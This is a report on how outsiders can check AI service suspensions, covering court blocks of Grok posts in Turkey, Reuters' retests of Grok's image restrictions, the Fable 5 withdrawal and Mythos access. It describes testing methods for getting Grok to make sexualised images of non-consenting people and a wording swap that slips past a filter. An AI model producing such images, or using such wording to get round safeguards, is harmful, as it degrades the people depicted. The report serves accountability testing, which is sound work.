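On 9 July 2025, an Ankara court blocked access to some of the content Grok had posted on X, on the grounds that it insulted the republic's founder, the president and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* cites law professor Yaman Akdeniz, who said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. It also reports that Grok itself was still accessible in Turkey.

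The Turkish court ordered the removal of specific content Grok had written, whereas Malaysia and Indonesia tried to stop people from using the chatbot. Yet when the Philippines later blocked Grok, in January 2026, its technology secretary, Henry Aguda, listed Turkey with the other two as countries that had taken similar action, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*.

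Network data could hardly have settled what happened in Turkey, and Global Voices cites none for its statement that Grok was accessible. A monitoring group such as NetBlocks can detect from network data that X as a whole has become slow or unreachable in a country, but not that 50 posts have disappeared. Turkish internet companies can't block single posts, so X has to hide them from visitors in Turkey, which makes this a geographic refusal at the level of a single page. A NetBlocks chart showing trouble reaching X would therefore have been weak evidence of a ban on Grok.

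The direct test is to open each listed post from a Turkish connection and again from abroad. If a post is missing only in Turkey, X has probably carried out the court's order. xAI had also announced that it was removing "inappropriate posts" itself, so if a post is missing everywhere, xAI or X has probably deleted it.

Turkish courts continued to block individual posts. The press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted found at least 12 blocked Grok posts in four cases, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group. In February 2025, courts blocked four posts about a deputy minister's relative who had allegedly obtained a civil service job without the required exam. They blocked three more in December 2025 about alleged stock market manipulation, three in March 2026 about a university appointment, and two in August 2026 about alleged fake diplomas.

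These 12 posts can't be the total, because the analysis covers blocks on grounds of national security and public order and evidently excludes the roughly 50 posts of July 2025, which the court considered insulting. The dates also suggest that there was an order against Grok's output before July, although Global Voices and others described the July order as the first.

In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered the entire @grok account blocked. The same analysis found that nobody had enforced the order. Over the following year, courts blocked eight more of the account's posts one at a time, which supports that finding. They would have had little reason to do so if X had already hidden the whole account from Turkish users.

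A list of court decisions would record the September order as a block of Grok, but a reader in Turkey could have opened the account's page and seen that it still worked. A tester who found the account working would have been wrong to conclude that no order existed, and X could still enforce the order at short notice.

### Suspending one function

While the three Southeast Asian governments were blocking websites, X promised to disable the function that had caused the trouble. It had already limited some image generation to paying users. According to Gizmodo, only subscribers could get images by tagging @grok, but anyone could still generate them for free on Grok's website.

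On 14 January X announced two further measures. The first applied worldwide, but only to the @grok account, which would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The second covered all users of Grok and X, and would "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever this was illegal. It wasn't immediately clear where that was, as AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) pointed out, so an outsider who obtains such an image can't always tell whether it breaks the promise.

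Reuters carried out the most thorough retest, for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, with invented stories in which the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45, that the images would be used to degrade them.

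The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that a chatbot can recognize and refuse such requests.

These results don't refute everything X announced. Reuters found that the public @grok account was producing far fewer sexualised images than before, so the first measure may have largely worked. eWeek, citing the Guardian, says users could still make explicit images with the separate Grok app. The Independent doesn't break the results down by country, which matters because an image made in New York contradicts the second measure only if it was illegal there. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have fallen under American federal law.

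The British results are stronger evidence against the geoblock. People who create such images without consent can be prosecuted in Britain, so the block should have applied there if it applied anywhere. A reporter in London gave Grok a photograph of a male colleague and said the man was shy and would hate to see himself in a bikini, and Grok produced an image of him in one. When the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child and asked for a more embarrassing pose, Grok produced two more images.

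### Why one request is not enough

A claim that a function has been suspended, like a claim that a model has been, is easier to disprove than to confirm. Confirmation is harder still because the same request to an image generator may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the second Reuters round, Grok produced no sexualised image for 14 of the 43 prompts. A tester who sent only one such prompt would have had about a one in three chance of getting no sexualised image, and might have reported that the function was gone. With three independent attempts, the chance of getting none falls to about 3%.

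If a restriction works most of the time, the tester needs many more attempts. Even if all 43 prompts in the second round had failed to produce such images, by the 3/n rule Grok could still have produced them for up to about 7% of similar requests.

Repeating the same prompt isn't enough either. Suppose the provider's filter rejects any request containing the word "bikini" but lets "swimwear" through. A tester could send the "bikini" request a thousand times, see it fail every time, and still not know that "swimwear" works. The tester has to vary the wording and the photograph. The country, account type and access route also have to vary, because X's own rules differed by all three. Requests within one conversation shouldn't count as fully separate attempts, because an image Grok has already produced may make the next one more likely.

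Comparisons over time are harder still. The success rate fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second, and Reuters couldn't determine whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the fall was random. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, or more often if the prompts weren't independent. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed between the rounds. Reuters also had no round from before 14 January, so its figures show that the restrictions often failed but not how much they had reduced the success rate.

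Testers also have to interpret refusals. Grok sometimes gave no response or a generic error message, and sometimes produced pictures of different people who appeared to be artificial. It returned a message describing the request as inappropriate only seven times. To tell refusals from faults, a tester could also request a harmless edit, such as a change of coat, to the same photograph from the same account.

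Reporters can't lawfully test one part of X's promise in this way. Much of the outrage concerned images of children, and a test that produced such an image would create illegal material. Reuters' reporters used their own photographs, so their results apply only to adults who had in fact agreed to take part.

### What the governments accepted as proof

At first, the governments demanded more than an announcement from X. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," Paraiso said in AFP's *Philippines says plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026), hours after X published its new rules. Malaysia said the same day that its regulators had found X's measures were "not done in totality". Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed the measures but continued its investigation into X.

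Malaysia then lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting at which X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place. Wong (2026), in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, writes that the decision followed X's "explanations and initial confirmations" and that monitoring would continue. The Philippines had restored access on 21 January. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) mentions a technical assessment by several agencies, which may well have included tests of Grok. Outsiders can't judge the value of such an assessment without the number of prompts and the results.

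Reuters ran its second round within a week of both decisions and still obtained sexualised images two times out of three. That is a reason to doubt X's assurances, but the reporters were in the United States and Britain, and Grok may have behaved differently in Manila or Kuala Lumpur. Neither the Malaysian regulator nor the Philippine cybercrime centre responded to Reuters' requests for comment. xAI answered detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies," the same reply it had given Gizmodo two weeks earlier.

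The promise made to the Philippines would have been the easiest to check. According to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the cybercrime centre said that Grok's developer had promised to stop using "any content manipulation" on its platform. This is much broader than a ban on bikini images where they are illegal, so anyone in Manila could have tested it by uploading a photograph of themselves and asking Grok to change the colour of their shirt.

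## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: one model withdrawn while the service kept running

Reporters who tested the Grok blocks often couldn't tell exactly what a government had switched off. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was easier to check. Programmers requested the model by name. One evening those requests began to fail, while requests for Anthropic's other models still went through.

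On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a few partners with fewer safeguards. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

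Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the bypass it had seen was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, and customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

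Only Anthropic has given the hour at which the directive arrived, but there is better evidence that it existed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, mentions a US official who confirmed the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

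Anthropic's service kept running while Fable 5 was suspended. GitHub (2026), which offers Anthropic's models in its programming assistant Copilot, told users on 12 June that Fable 5 was no longer available but that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft expanded its offering of Claude models during the suspension. A test of whether claude.ai loaded, like those OONI's volunteers run, would have found nothing unusual apart from occasional ordinary outages.

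### The minute of the cut-off

The best evidence of the withdrawal comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, noted at 9:01 pm Eastern that he could still use the model on Anthropic's website and in Claude Code, its programming tool. He also ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through the API, waited 60 seconds after each reply, and sent it again. He published the last three entries of the log, which are in Pacific time, three hours behind Eastern:

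| Attempt | Request sent | Result logged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6:56:50 pm | 6:56:55 pm | A greeting |
| 36 | 6:57:55 pm | 6:57:59 pm | A greeting |
| 37 | 6:58:59 pm | 6:59:00 pm | Error 404 |

Anthropic must have closed the model to this account between accepting attempt 36 and rejecting attempt 37. That window lasted at most 65 seconds and ended at 9:59 pm Eastern, about 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The greetings took four or five seconds and the error took about one, which suggests that Anthropic's servers rejected the last request before any model started answering.

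In the error message, Anthropic told customers that Claude Fable 5 was not available, recommended Opus 4.8, and linked to its statement. The message was unusually informative because it included the reason, which a customer cannot tell from OpenAI's "does not exist or you do not have access to it". It also came over an encrypted connection, so a network operator could hardly have forged it.

The log is weaker evidence about which model had been answering before the cut-off. Any Claude model could have produced "Hi! How can I help you today?" There is little reason to doubt that it was Fable 5 here, but if Anthropic had kept the name available and used Opus 4.8 to answer the requests, the script would have kept recording successes. Willison could time the withdrawal so precisely because Anthropic chose to return an error instead of switching to another model. To detect a silent substitution,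 he would have needed to compare the answers with reference samples.

### The status page was early

IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the entry on Anthropic's public status page, puts the announcement at 00:50 UTC on 13 June (8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June). Willison received his last reply from the model about 68 minutes later.

Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud platform, posted its own notice at 9:26 pm, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). The notice shows that Anthropic had made the request by then, but not that Amazon had finished revoking access. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru,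 *AI Gateway*, 2026).

| Eastern time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page lists both models as suspended | IsDown |
| 9:01 pm | Fable 5 still works on the website and in Claude Code | Willison |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | IsDown |
| 9:57:59 pm | Last reply through the API | Willison |
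| 9:59:00 pm | First error through the API | Willison |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports failing requests | Pingoru |

The status page was therefore wrong for at least one account for more than an hour. Anthropic may have posted the entry when staff began the work, or it may have removed access in stages and reached Willison's account late. Its longer statement was more accurate than the status heading because it said, in the present tense, that the company was "removing access".

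One log can't distinguish these explanations, but logs from a few hundred customers could, because they would show whether access ended everywhere within the same minute or over several hours. Nobody seems to have collected these records, though some may well exist, since Greenberg Traurig advised companies to document when their access stopped and which model replaced Fable 5.

Copies of status pages can also introduce errors. IsDown's longer list of Anthropic's incidents (2026) shows the suspension under 12 June at 00:50 UTC, which would be more than 20 hours before the directive arrived. The list apparently groups incidents by American date but gives times in UTC, since under 8 June an entry for 03:13 follows one for 22:20. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the correct date, 13 June. Both sites copy Anthropic's page, so even where they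 agree, their only evidence comes from the company whose claim is being checked.

Pulsetic also counts user reports, which peaked at one an hour during this incident, although Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The count may be low only because few people report problems to Pulsetic, or because users had already read the news and saw no reason to complain. Either way, complaint counts were nearly useless for detecting the withdrawal of one model, though they gave the earliest sign of trouble with ChatGPT in Russia.

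ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is less precise about the time, saying that Anthropic stopped access "this weekend", although Willison lost it on Friday evening. But it adds a second user's account. Its author found Fable 5 unavailable in both the API and the desktop app, and had to stop a programming project because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did the work much less accurately.

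### What the error codes mean

A web server returns a three-digit status code with every response. The codes have standard meanings, but each provider decides when to send each one.

| Code | Standard meaning | What it suggests about a model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Bad request | Usually a mistake in the request; some platforms also use it for a retired model |
| 403 | Forbidden | The provider recognises the request but refuses this account or country |
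| 404 | Not found | The model is withdrawn, hidden from this account, misspelled or nonexistent |
| 429 | Too many requests | The account has hit a rate limit, or capacity has run out |
| 500 | Internal error | Something has broken at the provider |
| 503, or 529 at Anthropic | Overloaded | The model probably exists but can't take the request now |

A monitor should treat 429, 500, 503 and 529 as inconclusive and try again later. Codes 403 and 404 are better evidence of a decision by the provider, but neither shows how many other accounts get the same response.

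Different platforms can also use different codes for the same event, so the text of the error message is usually more useful than the code. Anthropic used 404 for Fable 5. Google used 400 when it retired its version of the Grok 4.1 models in August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A program that looked only for 404 would have missed that retirement, and one that counted every 400 as a withdrawal would raise a false alarm whenever its own request contained a mistake.

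### Telling a withdrawal from an outage

After Fable 5 came back, it had several ordinary faults, which show what an outage of the same model looks like. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with it for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% and a maximum of 30.85%, so more than two-thirds of requests succeeded even at the worst point.

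A monitor that keeps trying can therefore rule out a partial outage quickly. If each request fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of k failures in a row is

q^k

With q = 0.3085, ten consecutive failures would occur about once in 128,000 tries if failures were independent. The monitor could observe such a run in ten minutes by sending one request a minute. In practice, failures cluster because one broken server can reject every request that reaches it, and q = 1 in a complete outage. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence against a partial fault, but it doesn't help rule out a complete outage.

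The error message helps distinguish the withdrawal of one model from a general outage. So does a control request to a second model, which also fails in a general outage. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported an outage across several Claude models on 23 June, in the middle of the suspension. A monitor that requested only Fable 5 would have recorded the same failure before, during and after that outage.

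One control model may not be enough. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 pm Eastern on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic had just begun directing users to Opus 4.8 in its error message, so the extra requests may have overloaded it. The timing could also be a coincidence, since at least one Claude model had a fault every day that week. In either case, a tester who used Opus 4.8 as the only control could have mistaken the withdrawal for a general outage.

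Failure rates for a whole service can hide failures in one model, so they can't replace testing the model itself. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that during another fault, on 29 July, failures for Fable 5 in Copilot peaked at 21%, while the average failure rate across all Copilot requests was 0.006%.

How long an error lasts is a further clue to its cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records a fault on 21 July that staff began investigating at 11:19 UTC and declared resolved at 12:07. If a model has returned the same error for a week, a fault of this kind is unlikely to be the cause.

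In the first hour, however, some faults look like a withdrawal. On 17 July, customers couldn't select Fable 5 on Anthropic's website, in Claude Code or in other products. Pingoru (2026) shows that Anthropic had mistakenly begun to require usage credits, a form of prepayment, for the model. The incident lasted 71 minutes. As in June, one model had disappeared from several access routes at once. Anthropic hadn't meant to remove it this time, but probes can't measure whether a removal is intentional.

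### The public monitors

During the suspension, at least two public websites automatically checked whether Fable 5 had returned. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes checking every five minutes through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models with one account. FableWatch checked every 60 seconds.

These sites improved on a status page in one respect, by sending requests to the model instead of repeating an announcement. They also checked a second route, OpenRouter. If Anthropic's API had refused the model while OpenRouter still returned answers, readers would have known that either the withdrawal was incomplete or something else was answering under the model's name.

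Checking more often dates a change more precisely but doesn't cover more customers. A monitor that checks every T minutes can date a change to within T minutes. If the model returns for d minutes, and d is less than T, the monitor has a d/T chance of detecting it. A five-minute monitor would therefore have had a 40% chance of detecting a two-minute return, while FableWatch would have been certain to detect it. Over 18 days, AI Pulse's schedule amounts to 5,184 checks of each route, and a check every minute amounts to 25,920. Neither number can be used as n in the 3/n formula, because checks that all come from one account cover only one of Anthropic's customers.

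AI Pulse's page is also a weak record because each new check replaces the last result. Someone checking in July what the monitor found on 18 June would need a saved copy or the site's own log. Willison's three published lines, which include the times, the command and the full error, are much more useful to a later investigator than a page that displays the word "suspended".

### A return that hadn't happened

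At least two websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 came back on 18 June. Tech Jack Solutions, an American technology site, wrote that after six days Anthropic had restored both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with identity checks and restrictions by nationality. In the article's verification note, the site acknowledged that the link to Anthropic's supposed announcement was broken and that no independent source had confirmed the details of the return.

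corsummit.netlify.app published much the same story without a correction, and added that Anthropic would introduce a fuller identity check around 8 July. Two articles with the same date and the same unusual details probably go back to one source, so the second adds little to the first.

On 22 June, Tech Jack Solutions withdrew the claim. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) says the site couldn't substantiate the return and that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. The correction wasn't quite complete, since a caption on the Tech Jack Solutions page still gave the length of the shutdown as six days.

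The site advised readers to treat any report of a return as unconfirmed until Anthropic or its status page announced one. That is reasonable for people without an account, but the status page had been more than an hour early on 12 June. A request to the model would have been better evidence and would have cost almost nothing. One genuine answer from the model confirms a claimed return, just as it would refute a claimed suspension, but failed requests can't fully refute a return.

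The false story was also harder to refute than it looks. According to both websites, Anthropic had restored access with controls based on nationality. A failed request from a programmer in Berlin would have been consistent with that, and so would one from an American who hadn't gone through the supposed identity check. To refute the story with a failed request, a tester would have needed an American account that had met every condition, which was impossible because the conditions didn't exist. The wording of the error would have helped, since a message that the model was unavailable to everyone differs from a request for proof of citizenship.

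Netlify opened an incident on 13 June because requests for Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru records that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although the model stayed unavailable for more than two weeks after that. Netlify probably meant that it had nothing left to fix, but a program that collects status pages, or a journalist working quickly, could easily have read "resolved" as "restored".

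Mistaken reports continued after the model actually returned. *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored*, on thenote.app, says the controls were lifted on 4 July and the model returned on 5 July, after an outage of 23 days. Outsiders had already been using the model for days by then.

### How the model came back

In its 30 June post, Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 the next day on its website, the API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and "as quickly as possible" through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In an update dated 1 July, it said access had been restored but did not give the time.

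The most detailed outside test took place on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the time as 3:50 pm in Japan on 1 July, which was 2:50 am Eastern and still 30 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Access on Bedrock therefore returned not long after access through Anthropic's own products, and possibly before it. Outsiders can't establish which came first without a log like Willison's for the return.

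Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services under contract, first looked at Amazon's catalogue. It listed Fable 5 as "ACTIVE" in five regions, the groups of data centres from which Amazon serves its customers. The company then sent requests by several routes and got different results:

| Route on Bedrock | Result |
|---|---|
| US profile, which spreads requests over three American regions | Answered |
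| Global profile, from Virginia | Internal server error on all three attempts |
| Global profile, from Tokyo | Error about the data-retention setting |
| Mantle, an interface modelled on Anthropic's own | Error 404 in all five regions |

A catalogue entry is therefore weak evidence that a model responds to requests. It shows what the platform intends to offer, which may differ from what its software actually serves. Someone who had tested only Mantle would have read that the model "does not exist" and might have concluded that the suspension was still in force on Amazon, while someone checking only the catalogue would have concluded that it was over in Tokyo.

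Some of these errors may have had nothing to do with the suspension. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect misuse, so a customer whose settings don't allow this can't use the model. The Tokyo error may have come from Classmethod's own configuration, though the company couldn't identify the cause. Classmethod hadn't tested Mantle before the suspension, so the 404 there may not have been new.

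Even the successful request leaves a small doubt about which model answered. Classmethod asked the model to confirm its name in one sentence, and it replied that it was Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, which is true of every Claude model. The evidence that Fable 5 answered is that Amazon accepted a request under that name.

Other platforms followed on 1 July, but their records are uneven. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) announced the model's return to a service run by the web company Vercel, which passes requests to many models. GitHub posted at 8:32 pm that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, according to a copy of the post at traeai (2026), which doesn't give the time zone. Amazon published an undated page saying that the model was available again. Google Cloud's release notes show that another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, arrived on 30 June, but the notes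 for July and August don't mention Fable 5. An outsider can't infer from this omission that the model was missing, because release notes mostly cover new products.

The missing hours help explain why reports of the suspension's length differ so much. Bove's headline gives two weeks, Axios counted 18 days, and Classmethod wrote of about three weeks. Willison's first error came 18 days and just under five hours before Classmethod's successful request. The two used different accounts and routes, so the interval doesn't measure how long any one customer lost the model, but no other published pair of times comes as close to doing so.

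The restored service also differed slightly from the old one. According to Zheng, the model was the same but Anthropic had updated the classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests for misuse. If they block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Vercel's service also has an option to try other models in a chosen order when Anthropic refuses a request. With this option on, a monitor could record a success when Fable 5 hadn't answered. Testers should turn such options off and use a harmless prompt, as Willison did.

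### Access the probes could not reach

Willison and the public monitors tested whether particular accounts could get an answer under the name claude-fable-5, so they would have missed an allow list that let other accounts keep using the model. There is no sign that Anthropic kept such a list for Fable 5. Amazon's notice referred to all users, but it only repeats Anthropic's request.

During the last days of the suspension, some outsiders had access to the same underlying model under another name. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. A monitor could therefore have correctly reported that Fable 5 was still offline even though Anthropic had not switched off the underlying model.

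A model can also have other names that customers never see. A company's software may use an alias, such as "best available model", that it translates into a particular model's name, or the company may buy a product that chooses the model for it. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to look for both, and to confirm whether any supplier was still passing requests to the suspended models. A customer can search its own systems for this, but an outsider can try only the names a provider has published and cannot list the private ones.

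Outsiders had no way to check whether the model was still being used inside Anthropic. The directive covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic announced that it was removing access for "all users", which could include staff or mean only customers. Its account of the following two weeks suggests that somebody kept running the model. Anthropic reports that it compared other models with Fable 5, trained a new classifier for it, and found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work could have used saved answers or the classifier alone, but a full test of the safeguards would normally involve running the model. Such testing would have been compatible with a suspension for customers, and Willison's script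 would have returned the same 404 throughout.

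## Claude Mythos and the US government: suspensions of access the public never had

Simon Willison could time the withdrawal of Fable 5 because Anthropic had been answering his requests until then. The public could not have run the same test on Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company offered only to organisations it had approved. It gave the first, Mythos Preview, to around 40 organisations in April 2026 and named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic considered a wider release too dangerous because of the model's skill at attacking computer systems.

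In February 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June the government's export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reportedly lost Mythos 5 as a result. In both cases outsiders had to rely on leaks, officials' statements and court papers.

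### Why a refusal carries no information

A failed request is evidence of a suspension only if it is more likely during a suspension than at other times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

odds of suspension after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal if suspended) ÷ P(refusal if not suspended)

If a Fable 5 customer's requests normally fail 1% of the time but always fail during a suspension, one failure makes the odds of a suspension 100 times higher (1 ÷ 0.01). Requests for Mythos from the public always fail, whether or not there is a suspension, so these failures leave the odds unchanged (1 ÷ 1), however many there are.

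Someone at an approved organisation could test whether that organisation still had access, but not whether others did. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, mentions unapproved users who reached Mythos through a contractor. They may also have been able to notice when it stopped responding, though they had good reason not to publish a log.

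### What the government ordered in February and March

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump responded by directing every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Republic reported that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal steps followed in March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

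| Date | Order | Who had to comply | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump: stop using Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency | At once; six months for the Pentagon |
| 27 February | Hegseth: no commercial activity with Anthropic | Military contractors, suppliers and partners | At once |
| 4 March | Hegseth: formal notice that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon and its contractors | At once |
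| 6 March | Pentagon's chief information officer: remove Anthropic's products | The Pentagon | As soon as practical, within 180 days |

These orders banned the use of Claude but did not withdraw access to it. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would temporarily continue to provide its services to the department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic complained in court that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

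The difference determines what counts as a breach. If a provider has withdrawn access, one answer from the model shows that the withdrawal is incomplete. Under a ban on use, the model may answer anyone who still has an account, so an investigator has to show that somebody covered by the ban sent a request. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official says they pay for Claude privately and get as much done with it in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. This shows that Anthropic still served the official as a private customer, but not whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

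Anthropic may not have known whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Military users reached Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The platform companies were probably better placed to know whether use had stopped.

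The deadlines also make breaches hard to identify. The deadline six months after Trump's order was 27 August, and the deadline 180 days after the chief information officer's order was 2 September. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, gives the Pentagon's deadline as 30 September. Evidence that a military office used Claude in May therefore doesn't show that it disobeyed.

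### The NSA and Mythos Preview

On 19 April, Axios cited two sources as saying that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters relayed the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it.

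Other sites repeated the claim with more certainty. Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026) relies on Axios's two sources, and the NSA had confirmed nothing, so the text doesn't support the headline. It also attributes the wider use to both sources, though Axios had only one source for it.

Even if the report was right, it isn't clear that the NSA was breaking the rules. Security Boulevard describes the six-month phase-out as a concession for systems that already contained Anthropic's technology. Mythos Preview was new in April, so the concession probably doesn't cover it. But VPNCentral's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist* cites a 5 March statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that the designation covered only use tied directly to Pentagon contracts. At least some of the NSA's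 access apparently came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. If Amodei was right and Glasswing involved no Pentagon contract, the designation may not have applied.

Outsiders also learned through leaks who lacked access to the model. Two days after the NSA story, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have access. The NSA's British counterparts have been more open, saying that they can use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

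Later evidence makes it much more likely that the NSA was using Mythos. In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed a handful of engineers inside the agency to help it use and adapt the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*. The newspaper's sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. The engineers would be well placed to know whether the NSA had lost access, but people working inside an intelligence agency can rarely talk about their work.

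The same month, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...", according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The Economist's defence editor later posted that a US official considered this a misunderstanding, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. The two accounts disagree about what Mythos did, but both imply that the NSA had used it. This supports Axios's story more strongly than any of the articles repeating it.

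### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

Officials were more willing to talk about older Claude models. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His statement is good evidence because he was speaking on the record about his own area of responsibility, and the admission was awkward for a department that had just called those products a security risk.

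On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said all the work in Maven, the Palantir system in which the military organises its intelligence data, had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported the figure as a share of the military's classified systems, but Michael could also have meant users or requests. The difference matters a lot if the remaining tenth included the heaviest users.

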